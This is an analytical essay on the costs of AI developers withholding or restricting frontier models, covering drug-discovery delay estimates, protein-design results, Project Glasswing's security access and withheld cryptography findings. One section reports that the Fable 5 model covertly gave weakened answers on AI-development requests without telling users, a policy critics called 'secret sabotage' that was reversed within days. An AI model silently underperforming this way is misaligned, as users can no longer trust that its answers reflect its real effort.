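Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a narrow lead may do better by withholding its best model. A lab that is far ahead can charge a large markup for access, but once several labs are nearly level, that markup shrinks and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products. A lab slightly ahead could use its model to build products that competitors with older models cannot match. The article concedes that this would probably wipe out the lab's revenue from selling access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea.

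In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) turns a similar trade-off into a formal model. One company sells access to its AI to several app makers and also runs a competing app. If it gives the app makers worse service, some of their customers move to its own app, but some app makers quit and stop paying for access. Worse service for rivals is profitable when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × r × e ÷ q

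On the left, α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI, m is the profit margin on the company's own app, S is that app's market share and s is the share of each rival app. On the right, p is the price of access, r is the chance that an app maker stays in the market, e measures how strongly r responds to the quality of service the app maker receives, and q is that quality. The company has more reason to give rivals worse service when the margin on its own app is high, and more reason to treat them well when the access price is high or app makers can easily leave.

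Besanson considers the risk low for Anthropic's consumer products and higher for coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on the same models. He adds that keeping a whole class of models from rivals, as with Mythos Preview, gives a more durable advantage than giving them slow service. But his model has only one supplier of AI, and he presents its numbers as illustrative. With several suppliers and software that lets customers switch between them, app makers leave more readily and the strategy becomes much less attractive.

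Using data from OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose market share at a rate equivalent to about 87% in a year. The figure is for a complete stop, so a lab that kept selling its second-best model would lose less.

In the invented case, the developer's own products would have to earn an extra $200 million a year because outsiders lacked the model. At $400 of profit per customer, that would take 500,000 additional customers. A developer with a popular coding tool might attract that many. This looks much harder in biology, because a medicine takes years to reach the market and a lead in AI may last only months.

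AI researchers disagree about whether labs will publicly release models that could speed up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, after inviting 182. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofits. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer to this question, half expected labs to keep these models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the others thought it would depend on the circumstances.

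"Holding a model back is expensive," said one participant, a startup founder, who argued that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing. Participants cited financial pressure as a reason to release in ten interviews. As reasons to withhold, they cited protecting a competitive advantage in 12 interviews and limited computing in ten. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries.

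Field and colleagues did not draw a random sample, and none of these remarks measures a cost. The founder's argument is also weaker now. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz, so it could afford to forgo some sales. Its pending share sale makes that harder, however, since public investors will also look for growth.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to invited organizations, but in June 2026 it began selling a model of the same class to the public, with some subjects blocked. Of these subjects, AI development best fits the hoarding argument.

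### The restriction on AI development work

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic also limited the model's help with building frontier language models. The limits covered areas such as systems that feed data into training, infrastructure for training on many machines, and AI chip design. Unlike the biology safeguards, these limits were invisible. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by altering the prompt or the model's internal processing. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the original text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

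Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, gives the company's reasons. Anthropic feared speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban would not stop the developers most willing to break it.

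Critics thought Anthropic was holding back its competitors, as Sharon Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it supported the view that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, warned that the limits would also hurt people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. The post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* was milder, saying that the motive might be partly competitive and partly about safety, and that Anthropic was entitled to act on either.

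The direct loss to Anthropic was probably small. If the 0.03% applied to the whole company and that traffic earned average revenue, the loss at third-quarter sales would be about $20 million a year, or $9 million in profit at PitchBook's margin. A very small slowdown in rivals' progress could offset that loss. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a version loses share roughly in proportion to how fast its rivals improve, so in a market of constant size, slowing all rivals by about 0.04%, or three to four hours of progress a year, would recover the $9 million.

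The restriction may not have slowed rivals even that much, because the largest can use their own strong models instead. The loss could also be far bigger than $9 million, because the affected organizations may be heavy users. If they supplied 1% of Anthropic's revenue and all of them left, Anthropic would lose about $300 million in profit. A negative private cost is therefore plausible here, but public data are not enough to establish it.

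Estimating the developer's loss would not settle the argument about motives either. Anthropic argues on safety grounds for slowing less careful developers, but it would also profit from slower competitors, so the same policy serves both aims. Howard's objection is more relevant to motives, because a company worried about the overall pace of AI would have reason to limit itself too. Anthropic seems to plan the opposite, since Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as describing a business plan centered on using AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails.

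Hiding the restriction added a separate cost. Customers who had nothing to do with AI development could no longer be sure that a poor answer was the best the model could give. If that distrust had reduced revenue by 0.1%, the developer would have lost about $30 million in profit, three times the direct loss.

Anthropic changed the policy within about two days. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction but made it visible, so Fable 5 now sends flagged requests to an Opus model and notifies the user. That probably reduced whatever advantage Anthropic gained over its rivals, because an engineer who sees the notice can take the question elsewhere instead of losing days to bad advice.

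## Estimating losses in medicine and science

When a developer turns biologists away, the lost sales reduce the revenue in its accounts. But the patients who lose most may never learn that a treatment could have reached them sooner, so an analyst cannot survey them. An estimate of their losses has to start from the research projects that the restriction slows.

### The delay calculation

A first estimate needs four numbers:

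expected loss = projects affected × chance that each succeeds × delay in years × value of one year of the result

Medicine mostly produces health, which economists measure in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in a condition that people rate half as good counts as 0.5. A drug that raises a patient from 0.5 to 0.75 for four years adds one QALY, as does a drug that gives someone an extra year in full health.

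In the invented biology case, a project may lead to a therapy that adds 20,000 years of health annually, perhaps by giving 100,000 patients a fifth of a year each. At $100,000 per year of health, the therapy is worth $2,000 million a year. A six-month delay would cost $1,000 million if the therapy were certain to work. With a 5% chance of success, the expected loss is $50 million. For twenty such projects, the expected loss is $1,000 million, which is the case's whole spillover and nearly two thirds of its $1,580 million social cost.

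This figure includes only the health value beyond what patients and insurers pay for the drug. If a year of health is worth $150,000 and the insurer pays $50,000 for each year the drug adds, the figure includes the remaining $100,000. It excludes the drug company's profit on the $50,000, which is already counted as user surplus because the drug company is the AI developer's customer.

The year-long restriction delays the drug by only six months, because biologists keep working with weaker models and other tools. Patients lose more than the benefit of the first six months after approval, when few doctors prescribe a new drug. The delay pushes back the whole rise in use, so by the time something better replaces the drug, patients have missed six months near its peak use.

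Twenty projects that each have a 5% chance of success produce one therapy on average. If their chances are independent, there is still a 36% chance that all of them fail and patients lose nothing from the delay. The estimate also isn't adjusted for timing. If the therapies are ten years away and the analyst discounts future health at 3% a year, an estimate of $1,000 million falls to about $740 million.

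The table shows how far other assumptions move the total.

| Changed assumption (all invented) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million |
| The chance of success is 1.6% | $320 million |
| The restriction affects five projects | $250 million |
| The delay is one month | $167 million |
| The restriction also cuts the chance of success from 5% to 4%, and nobody else would find the therapy for ten years | $4,800 million |

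A 5% chance of approval is probably too high for a project that is still choosing its molecule. *Engineering the Future of R&D* (2025), a proposal for AI-driven biotechnology districts, cites an approval rate of 8% for drugs that enter clinical trials. At that rate, an early project would have a 5% chance only if more than 60% of such projects reached a trial. If one in five did, the chance would be 1.6%.

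The number of projects a restriction affects depends on how broad it is. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to the public. They want safety testing to concentrate first on capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. A restriction limited to those capabilities would affect few drug projects. Fable 5's block on molecular design is much broader, since most drug projects have to design or choose a molecule.

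The last row of the table matters most. The basic formula assumes that a restriction only delays discoveries, but some projects may never start, or may miss the idea that would have made them work. Patients then go without the therapy until someone else finds it. A one-percentage-point drop in the chance of success causes four times the loss of the original six-month delay.

### What the protein-design tests measured

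The best public evidence of what biologists are missing comes from designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source tools for designing proteins and predicting their shapes, then sent the designs to two outside organizations for laboratory tests. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs bound, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. On three targets, the model's designs bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in competitions held by Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company. The comparison for one of these targets, a Nipah virus protein, leaves out a rival design that binds a different part of the protein about as tightly as Mythos 5.1's best.

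Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives more detail on an earlier campaign with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The models chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran the design tools for 24 to 48 hours and delivered 30 ranked designs per target, with no human help on design decisions. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made every protein exactly as designed and measured its binding. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound. Anthropic reports a rate of 49% among the designs that the models ranked first.

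The 10% to 15% baseline is an average from Proteinbase, a public collection of designs. Hit rates vary widely by target, and in the earlier campaign they ranged from zero to 90%. Claude reached 80% on a protein called TREM2, but Adaptyv Bio reports that entrants in its own competition had already reached 38.3%. The choice of targets may therefore explain some of the gap between 50% and the baseline.

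The loss from a restriction is better estimated by comparing the withheld model with whatever biologists can still use. When both models worked on all their targets in one session, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% and Opus 4.8 had 22.6%. Only Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, the inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks. Opus 4.8 also answered the biology questions that were blocked on Fable 5 in June. If customers could get the same performance from Opus 4.8, withholding Mythos Preview lowered their hit rate by about four percentage points.

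Specialized tools narrow the gap further for some projects. *Latent-X* (2025) describes a protein-design model with hit rates for macrocyclic peptides, which are small ring-shaped molecules, above 90% on every benchmark target. These peptides are a different kind of binder, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a team that can use one of these peptides may not need Mythos.

### Why more binders do not mean as many more cures

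A drug project needs only a few good binders. If each design has a 12.5% chance of binding, a laboratory has to order 23 designs to be 95% sure of getting at least one binder. At 50%, it has to order five. The project moves on to its next step in either case, but the better model saves the cost of making and testing 18 proteins, and perhaps some weeks if the laboratory would have needed a second round.

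That arithmetic treats each design as an independent draw, which is wrong for hard targets. In the earlier campaign, none of 90 designs was a confirmed binder for maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives binders little to attach to. A model that solved targets where every other tool fails would make new projects possible, which would be worth far more than saving 18 tests. An average hit rate does not distinguish such a model from one that only reduces the number of tests.

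Even a protein that binds tightly to its target is far from being a medicine. Anthropic calls it "just the first step" and notes that the small proteins Claude designed are not a standard type of drug. A candidate also has to reach the right tissue, have a useful effect there and avoid harming the rest of the body. Even if it binds perfectly, its target can have little to do with the disease. Quadrupling the hit rate may therefore lead to few or no additional cures.

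The time saved is easier to estimate. Designing a binder for one target has historically taken a specialist weeks or months, and laboratory testing still takes weeks. In June, Anthropic said its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. At that rate, three months of design would take nine days, a saving of less than three months. A six-month delay is therefore plausible only if the withheld model also speeds up other early work, such as choosing the target.

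Some of that other work can be done with generally available models. One of them, Opus 5, took less than 25 minutes to turn a contract laboratory's raw files into an analysis of a compound's structure and purity, and its results closely matched the laboratory's own. The laboratory had taken four days to produce its finished report. Biologists can get this speed-up without Mythos, so it does not add to the losses from restricting Mythos.

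### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Many biologists doubt that better reasoning would bring medicines much sooner, whoever had access to it. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist on Cremieux's blog, argues that progress requires researchers "to sample, slowly, from the complex distributions of real-world biology". There are about 10⁶⁰ drug-like small molecules, and the biologist doubts that even a superhuman intelligence could efficiently find the best one by reasoning.

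The post is partly a reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has suggested that AI analysis could soon replace slow steps in drug testing, for example by choosing doses more accurately and simulating part of a trial's control group. The biologist answers that a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, costs about $100 million, so companies have probably already chosen the dose with care. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026), a paper on computer models of patients, gives the biologist some support, finding that the main gaps are in data and validation and that more computing power does not establish that a simulation is clinically valid.

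Transformer, a publication about AI, raises the objection that researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a cancer treatment keeps patients in remission for five years. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, notes that improving the odds that a drug works doesn't speed up proving that it works.

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI coding agents, makes a similar-sounding but different argument. *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that the size of the world economy limits medical progress. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because it needed liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it helped few patients until wartime industry learned to grow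 it in bulk.

That history is a good reason to doubt that AI research alone will extend lives past 120, the goal Barnett and colleagues discuss. It is much less relevant to twenty ordinary drug projects that can use existing factories and hospitals. The essay also doesn't independently support the anonymous biologist, because Mechanize sponsored the Cremieux post, which quotes the essay at length.

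The bottleneck objection also weakens the biologist's own complaint about Fable 5's safeguards. If reasoning contributes little to new medicines, blocking an AI model delays few of them, and the social cost of the restriction is small. Yet the biologist ends the same post by saying that frontier models could save millions of lives.

### Rentosertib's timetable

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that shortens life. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, so the drug's history is a useful check on how much time design takes.

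| Stage | Timing |
|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | 18 months |
| Phase 1, in healthy volunteers | From November 2021 |
| Phase 2a, 71 patients over 12 weeks | July 2023 to June 2024 |
| Phase 3, 320 patients over 52 weeks | First dose September 9, 2026 |
| Approval, if all goes well | 2029 or 2030 |

The timings up to 2024 come from an unofficial tracker, *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, and the Phase 3 trial design comes from Insilico. The approval date is based on the lead investigator's estimate of three to four years, given in the company's September 2026 announcement of the first dose.

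On this schedule, rentosertib will take eight or nine years to go from its first human trial to approval. The 18 months of design are about 15% of the total, or less if the analyst includes the safety studies between design and Phase 1. A model that designed the molecule instantly would have shortened the wait by at most a sixth, so the biologist is right about where most of the time goes.

Much of that time is not spent watching patients, however. Phase 2a lasted nearly a year, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. More than two years then passed before the first Phase 3 dose, while the company pursued a second trial in the United States and met regulators. AI could shorten some of this. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using it to match patients to trials, which now means reading charts and health records by hand. But a block on virology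 or molecular design should hardly affect that use, so the time it could save is not lost to the restriction.

Rentosertib may still fail. *AI Meets IPF* reports that several drugs for the same disease have failed in late trials over the past decade. Rentosertib is also a single drug, designed with specialized software years before Mythos existed, so it is better evidence of how long trials take than of what a withheld model could do.

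### Early design and failed candidates

The stages of drug development run in sequence, so six extra months of design delay approval by six months, whether the trials take two years or nine. If a better model had cut a third from rentosertib's 18 months of design, patients could have had the drug six months sooner with the same trials.

This reply fails if drug candidates have to queue for trials. When hospitals can run only so many trials for a disease, a molecule that is ready early waits longer, so restricting design causes no delay. Better design would still be valuable, because it could fill those trials with more promising molecules.

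At an approval rate of 8%, companies test 12 or 13 drugs in people for every one that reaches the market. At 10%, they would test ten. Each failure takes years of work by researchers and patients, so a model that helped to weed out bad candidates could lead to more therapies even if no trial finished faster. Teslo's point applies to the time it takes to prove one drug, but not to the number of drugs companies have to try.

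This second benefit is still unproven. The laboratory tests of Mythos 5.1 measured binding, and nobody will know for years whether drugs that begin with its designs do better in trials. The case that a block on molecular design delays early design work by weeks or a few months is much stronger. For projects already in trials, an analyst should assume a delay close to zero. The invented case therefore makes sense only if all twenty projects are at an early stage, and even then six months is high.

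### Basic science

Losses from delaying a discovery about how cells work are harder to estimate than losses from delaying a therapy, whose patients an analyst can at least try to count. The discovery may help a thousand later projects or none, and often nobody can say which until decades later. Transformer describes how structural biologists spent about 50 years working out the shapes of proteins, often taking years to solve a handful. Google DeepMind later used their results, collected in the Protein Data Bank, to train AlphaFold, a system that predicts those shapes. An economist estimating in 1980 what would be lost by delaying one protein structure for six months could not have included its contribution to AlphaFold.

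One way around this is to use an average return for science as a whole. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) models that return by weighing the benefits of science to health and income against the damage that engineered pandemics might do, using historical trends and forecasts by subject experts and practised forecasters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Clancy illustrated the stakes with a return of $70 in social value for each dollar spent on science.

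At that rate, a restriction that wasted about $14 million of research would cost society another $1,000 million. But the average covers every kind of science, and the blocked work may be worth much more or much less than average. Part of the $70 presumably comes from new medicines, so adding it to the estimate for therapies would count some patients twice. Research is also not wasted if another laboratory gets the same result a year later. For these reasons the invented case leaves out basic science, so its $1,000 million is too low by an unknown amount.

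AI will probably speed up some fields well before others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that mathematics and theory will gain first, because software can easily check a proof. A biology safeguard does little to slow those fields. Within biology, a restriction probably causes the largest losses in computational work, where researchers can check a result without waiting for cells to grow.

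Vetted access can recover more of the loss in basic science than one would expect from the number of vetted researchers, as long as they publish what they make. For example, Mythos 5.1 sped up open-source biology models. Anthropic estimates that the faster versions cut computing costs by 30% to 60% for large analyses, such as testing every possible mutation near every human gene. Anthropic planned to publish the code, which any laboratory could then use without access to Mythos. A drug company with vetted access has more reason to keep its improvements to itself.

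### Medical questions blocked by mistake

At its launch, Fable 5 also handed over harmless questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology coursework. Since August it has answered most such questions. The loss from these mistakes is worth estimating separately because it affects patients immediately and does not depend on a drug passing ten years of trials.

The people who asked still got an answer from an Opus model, so they lost only the difference between two AI answers, which may have been small. UCSF's *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system that supported clinicians' decisions improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. If having the AI did not measurably change that outcome, having a slightly better one might matter even less. But a person at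 home without a clinician could benefit more, and a trial of ordinary care can miss rare cases in which one good answer saves a life.

Rare cases could make up most of the total. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10 million medical questions in a year, and in one case out of 10,000 the better model would have persuaded someone to see a doctor in time, gaining them a tenth of a healthy year. The loss is 100 quality-adjusted life years, or $10 million. To match the $1,000 million from the drug projects, one question in every 100 would have to be such a case, which is hard to believe when the weaker model is also good.

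A developer could measure this instead of guessing. It could sample wrongly blocked questions, collect answers from both models, and ask doctors how often the difference between the answers would change what the patient should do. The doctors would not know which model wrote each answer.

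## Estimating losses in security research

Restricting security research can harm more people than restricting biology research, and sooner, because a patch, the small change that repairs a flaw in a program, can reach users within weeks, while a new drug needs years of trials. The patch also protects everyone who installs it, whereas the drug helps only the patients who take it.

Whoever finds a security flaw receives little of the value of fixing it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview searched OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The search took 1,000 runs, turned up several bugs, and cost $20,000 in computing, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Firewall owners got the patch without paying for the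 search, so sales figures don't measure what it was worth to them.

Useful and harmful work also overlap more in security than in most of medicine. The people who maintain a program can use a list of its flaws to repair it, and an attacker can use the same list to break in. An analyst has to value the repairs separately from the attacks.

### The value of a patch

In another invented case, a developer withholds a model that would find 100 serious flaws in widely used software. Each flaw has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million loss before someone finds and fixes the flaw by other means. Fixing one flaw therefore prevents an expected loss of $1 million, and fixing all 100 prevents $100 million. If the developer gives the model to vetted teams and they find and fix 70 of the flaws, an expected loss of $30 million remains.

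The 2% covers only attackers using the tools they already have. If the developer released the model to everyone, some attackers would use it too, and the damage they did should be counted as harm avoided by withholding. Suppose that damage is $60 million. Withholding then costs $30 million and prevents $60 million in damage, leaving society $30 million better off. An analyst who also subtracts the damage from the value of the patches counts it twice, and gets a social cost of minus $30 million and a net benefit of $90 million instead of $30 million.

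The remaining loss also depends on which flaws the vetted teams miss. If the 30 they miss are in hospital software and old industrial equipment, where flaws can go unrepaired for years, the chance of a costly attack might be 4%, and the loss would be $60 million. If outsiders can find 20 of the 30 with a public model, the loss is $10 million. If maintainers can repair only 70 flaws a year, no matter how many people report, the loss is close to zero.

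Real values for the chance and size of an attack are hard to find. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year. If the 10,000 serious flaws that early users of Mythos Preview found each led to an average loss of $1 million, the total would be $10 billion, or 2% of that. This isn't absurd, but $1 million may well be too high for an average flaw, because attackers probably never use most flaws and they have other ways in, such as stolen passwords.

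### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

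Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. Once the credits ended, participants would pay five times the price of Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time.

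Anthropic's May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

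The Mozilla result is the most useful of these for estimating a loss because it compares the withheld model with a public one. At that ratio, a browser maker outside the program would have missed about nine in ten flaws. The ratio is rough because the two browser versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be of high or critical severity.

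A flaw stays dangerous until maintainers fix it and users install the fix. By May 22, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts flaws of every severity and finds a lower rate, with 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects. Both counts came well before the end of the 90 days that maintainers normally get before finders publish a flaw. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix.

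Letting more people search open-source code that spring would probably have led to few extra patches. Companies that repair their own code had a smaller backlog of flaws to fix. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a public model, through the scanning product Claude Security. The largest losses from exclusion are therefore likely to be in software that the excluded organization could have both searched and repaired.

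### A head start for chosen defenders

Anthropic wanted the maintainers of the most widely used software to fix its flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. It thought similar models would soon spread, perhaps to developers who would release them without safeguards. A head start is efficient because a few organizations can protect a very large number of users by patching their software. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

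In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie agree that large vendors should be able to patch first, but they object that one private company with limited staff and knowledge was deciding whose systems to defend first. They argue that about 50 companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. A language model works best on code similar to its training data, such as Linux and the main browsers. Medical devices, regional banks and industrial controls run on less familiar software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks, while the defenders who know the field best have no access to it.

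If this is right, vetted teams in the hypothetical case would not find the 30 missed flaws however long they searched, because finding them takes the knowledge of people outside the program.

Schneier and Lie also doubt how far ahead the model was. Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This is limited evidence, because confirming a flaw that someone has already described is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Aisle's result also weakens the complaint about exclusion, because outsiders who can do the same work with a public model lose little.

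They also complained that Anthropic had shown its successes without saying how often the model raised false alarms. The May figures partly address this complaint. Roughly one in ten of the reported serious flaws that reviewers checked was not real. That rate is workable for a security team, but a volunteer with 20 reports to read might still resent spending an evening on the two false ones.

The difference between the models may overstate what outsiders lost because of the restriction, since safety may not have been the only obstacle to a wider release. Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic probably lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, and may also have wanted to keep its lead over competitors. If it did lack the capacity, many excluded users would have had to wait anyway.

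### Who stayed outside

The best public evidence of who was missing at first comes from Anthropic, which said when it expanded the original group that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented. Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. By June it had admitted roughly 200 organizations, at most one in 1,000 of that total. The share left out greatly overstates the loss, because many outsiders run software that the 200 maintain.

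A small company that runs its website on Linux gets the same Linux patches as Google. But if the company wrote its own billing system, nobody in the program is likely to search that code for flaws. Similarly, a government ministry outside the program benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but not when the flaw is in a tax system that only the ministry uses. Foreign organizations also had less reliable access. When Anthropic ended the June suspension of Mythos 5, it did so for US organizations first.

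Direct testimony from outsiders is scarce. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tested Fable 5 soon after its release in June. He told CSO, a security publication, that it automatically handed his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics to a weaker model. People need this work done when their systems are already under attack, and delay can be expensive. But one expert's early tests don't show how often this happened or how much worse the weaker model's help was.

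A fair estimate would need a sample of excluded organizations. An analyst could give half of them access for a month, then compare how many serious flaws each half found and repaired. Whenever Anthropic expands a program and has more qualified applicants than places, it could run this experiment by choosing among them at random.

### What Fable 5.1 gave back

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, lets anyone search for flaws in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code while attackers often don't. The model still blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form that customers receive. A hospital that wants to test the software in a scanner it bought may have only the compiled version. The remaining restriction therefore affects some of the users Schneier and Lie worried about.

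Fable 5.1 is also less likely to interrupt the kind of defensive work Lee described, including incident response, secure coding and fixing known flaws. According to Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on a software vendor's blog, the 60% cut in cybersecurity interventions that Axios reported applies to sessions in the coding tool Claude Code. The remaining interventions cover dual-use work such as building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Defenders also build exploits to prove that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. On most interfaces, requests for dual-use work go to Opus 4.8.

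Anthropic's tests with safeguards switched off suggest which skill outsiders were still missing in September.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials on open-source code in which the model found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Targets in the same test where the model took control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Working exploits for part of Firefox, in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

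The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, and everyone could already use Opus 5 to search source code, so on this test a defender lost little by searching with Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5.1. But the restricted models were far better at exploiting flaws. Anthropic picked starting points in programs where it already knew that some input caused a crash, so the test may miss differences on better-hidden flaws. Still, the similar search results differ greatly from Mozilla's tenfold gap in the spring.

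By September, most of the loss to outsiders with access to their own source code was probably a reduced ability to sort flaws by urgency. That can matter a great deal to a team with 500 reports and time to fix 50. But it is a much smaller loss than being unable to find the flaws at all, so an estimate based on the April announcement would be badly out of date.

Outsiders can now get some of the restricted model's help without direct access. Claude Security, which scans code and proposes patches, has run on Mythos models since September and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. Volunteer maintainers without an enterprise contract can't use it. Security professionals can also apply for direct access through the Cyber Verification Program, whose October expansion covers Mythos 5.1 and the cheaper Opus 5.5.

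### As the head start ends

The loss from exclusion falls when outsiders get a good substitute, whether from the same developer or a rival. In the invented case, the $30 million loss is $2.5 million a month if the danger is spread evenly over the year. If a public model that can find the same flaws arrives after six months, outsiders can search for themselves. They then lose almost nothing during the second half of the restriction, and the total loss falls to about $15 million.

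Avoided harm falls at the same time, as in the saponin case, because attackers can use the public model too.

A rival's release can be dangerous for anyone who had no earlier access. If the rival's model gives attackers a 1% chance of exploiting each of the 30 remaining flaws in the weeks before outsiders can fix them, the expected damage is another $15 million, which brings the total back to $30 million. This damage is part of the social cost of withholding, because outsiders with earlier access would already have patched the flaws, and withholding doesn't stop attackers from using the rival's model. A developer that expects a rival's release in six months can reduce the damage by giving more defenders access before then.

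Anthropic expected rivals to catch up with Mythos Preview during a period that began in December 2026. Within days of the April announcement, OpenAI had announced its own restricted security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. A restricted rival doesn't end the head start, because most outsiders and most attackers still lack access to such a model. In an open letter in August, AI developers and other companies predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become more numerous and more complicated in the coming months (reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

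How long it takes to repair flaws limits what a head start can achieve. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Six months is plenty of time for Mozilla to fix its own browser, but it may be far too little for a water company that has to wait for a supplier's update and then shut down equipment to install it.

### Withheld findings in cryptography

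A developer can withhold a model's discoveries as well as the model itself. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

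Once most users have installed a patch, the finder of a software flaw can safely publish the details. A mathematical weakness in encryption can't be patched this way, so everyone who relies on the encryption has to move to a different kind, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The findings could remain dangerous, and therefore secret, for much longer than the details of a browser bug.

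Keeping the method secret does little harm to ordinary users, because they can change their encryption without knowing how the attack works. They need only a credible warning, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued one on December 2. Outside researchers bear most of the loss, because they cannot check the result, look for related weaknesses or advise on which systems should change encryption first.

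Stopping the research is a larger step. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Jim VandeHei (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He writes that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the work.

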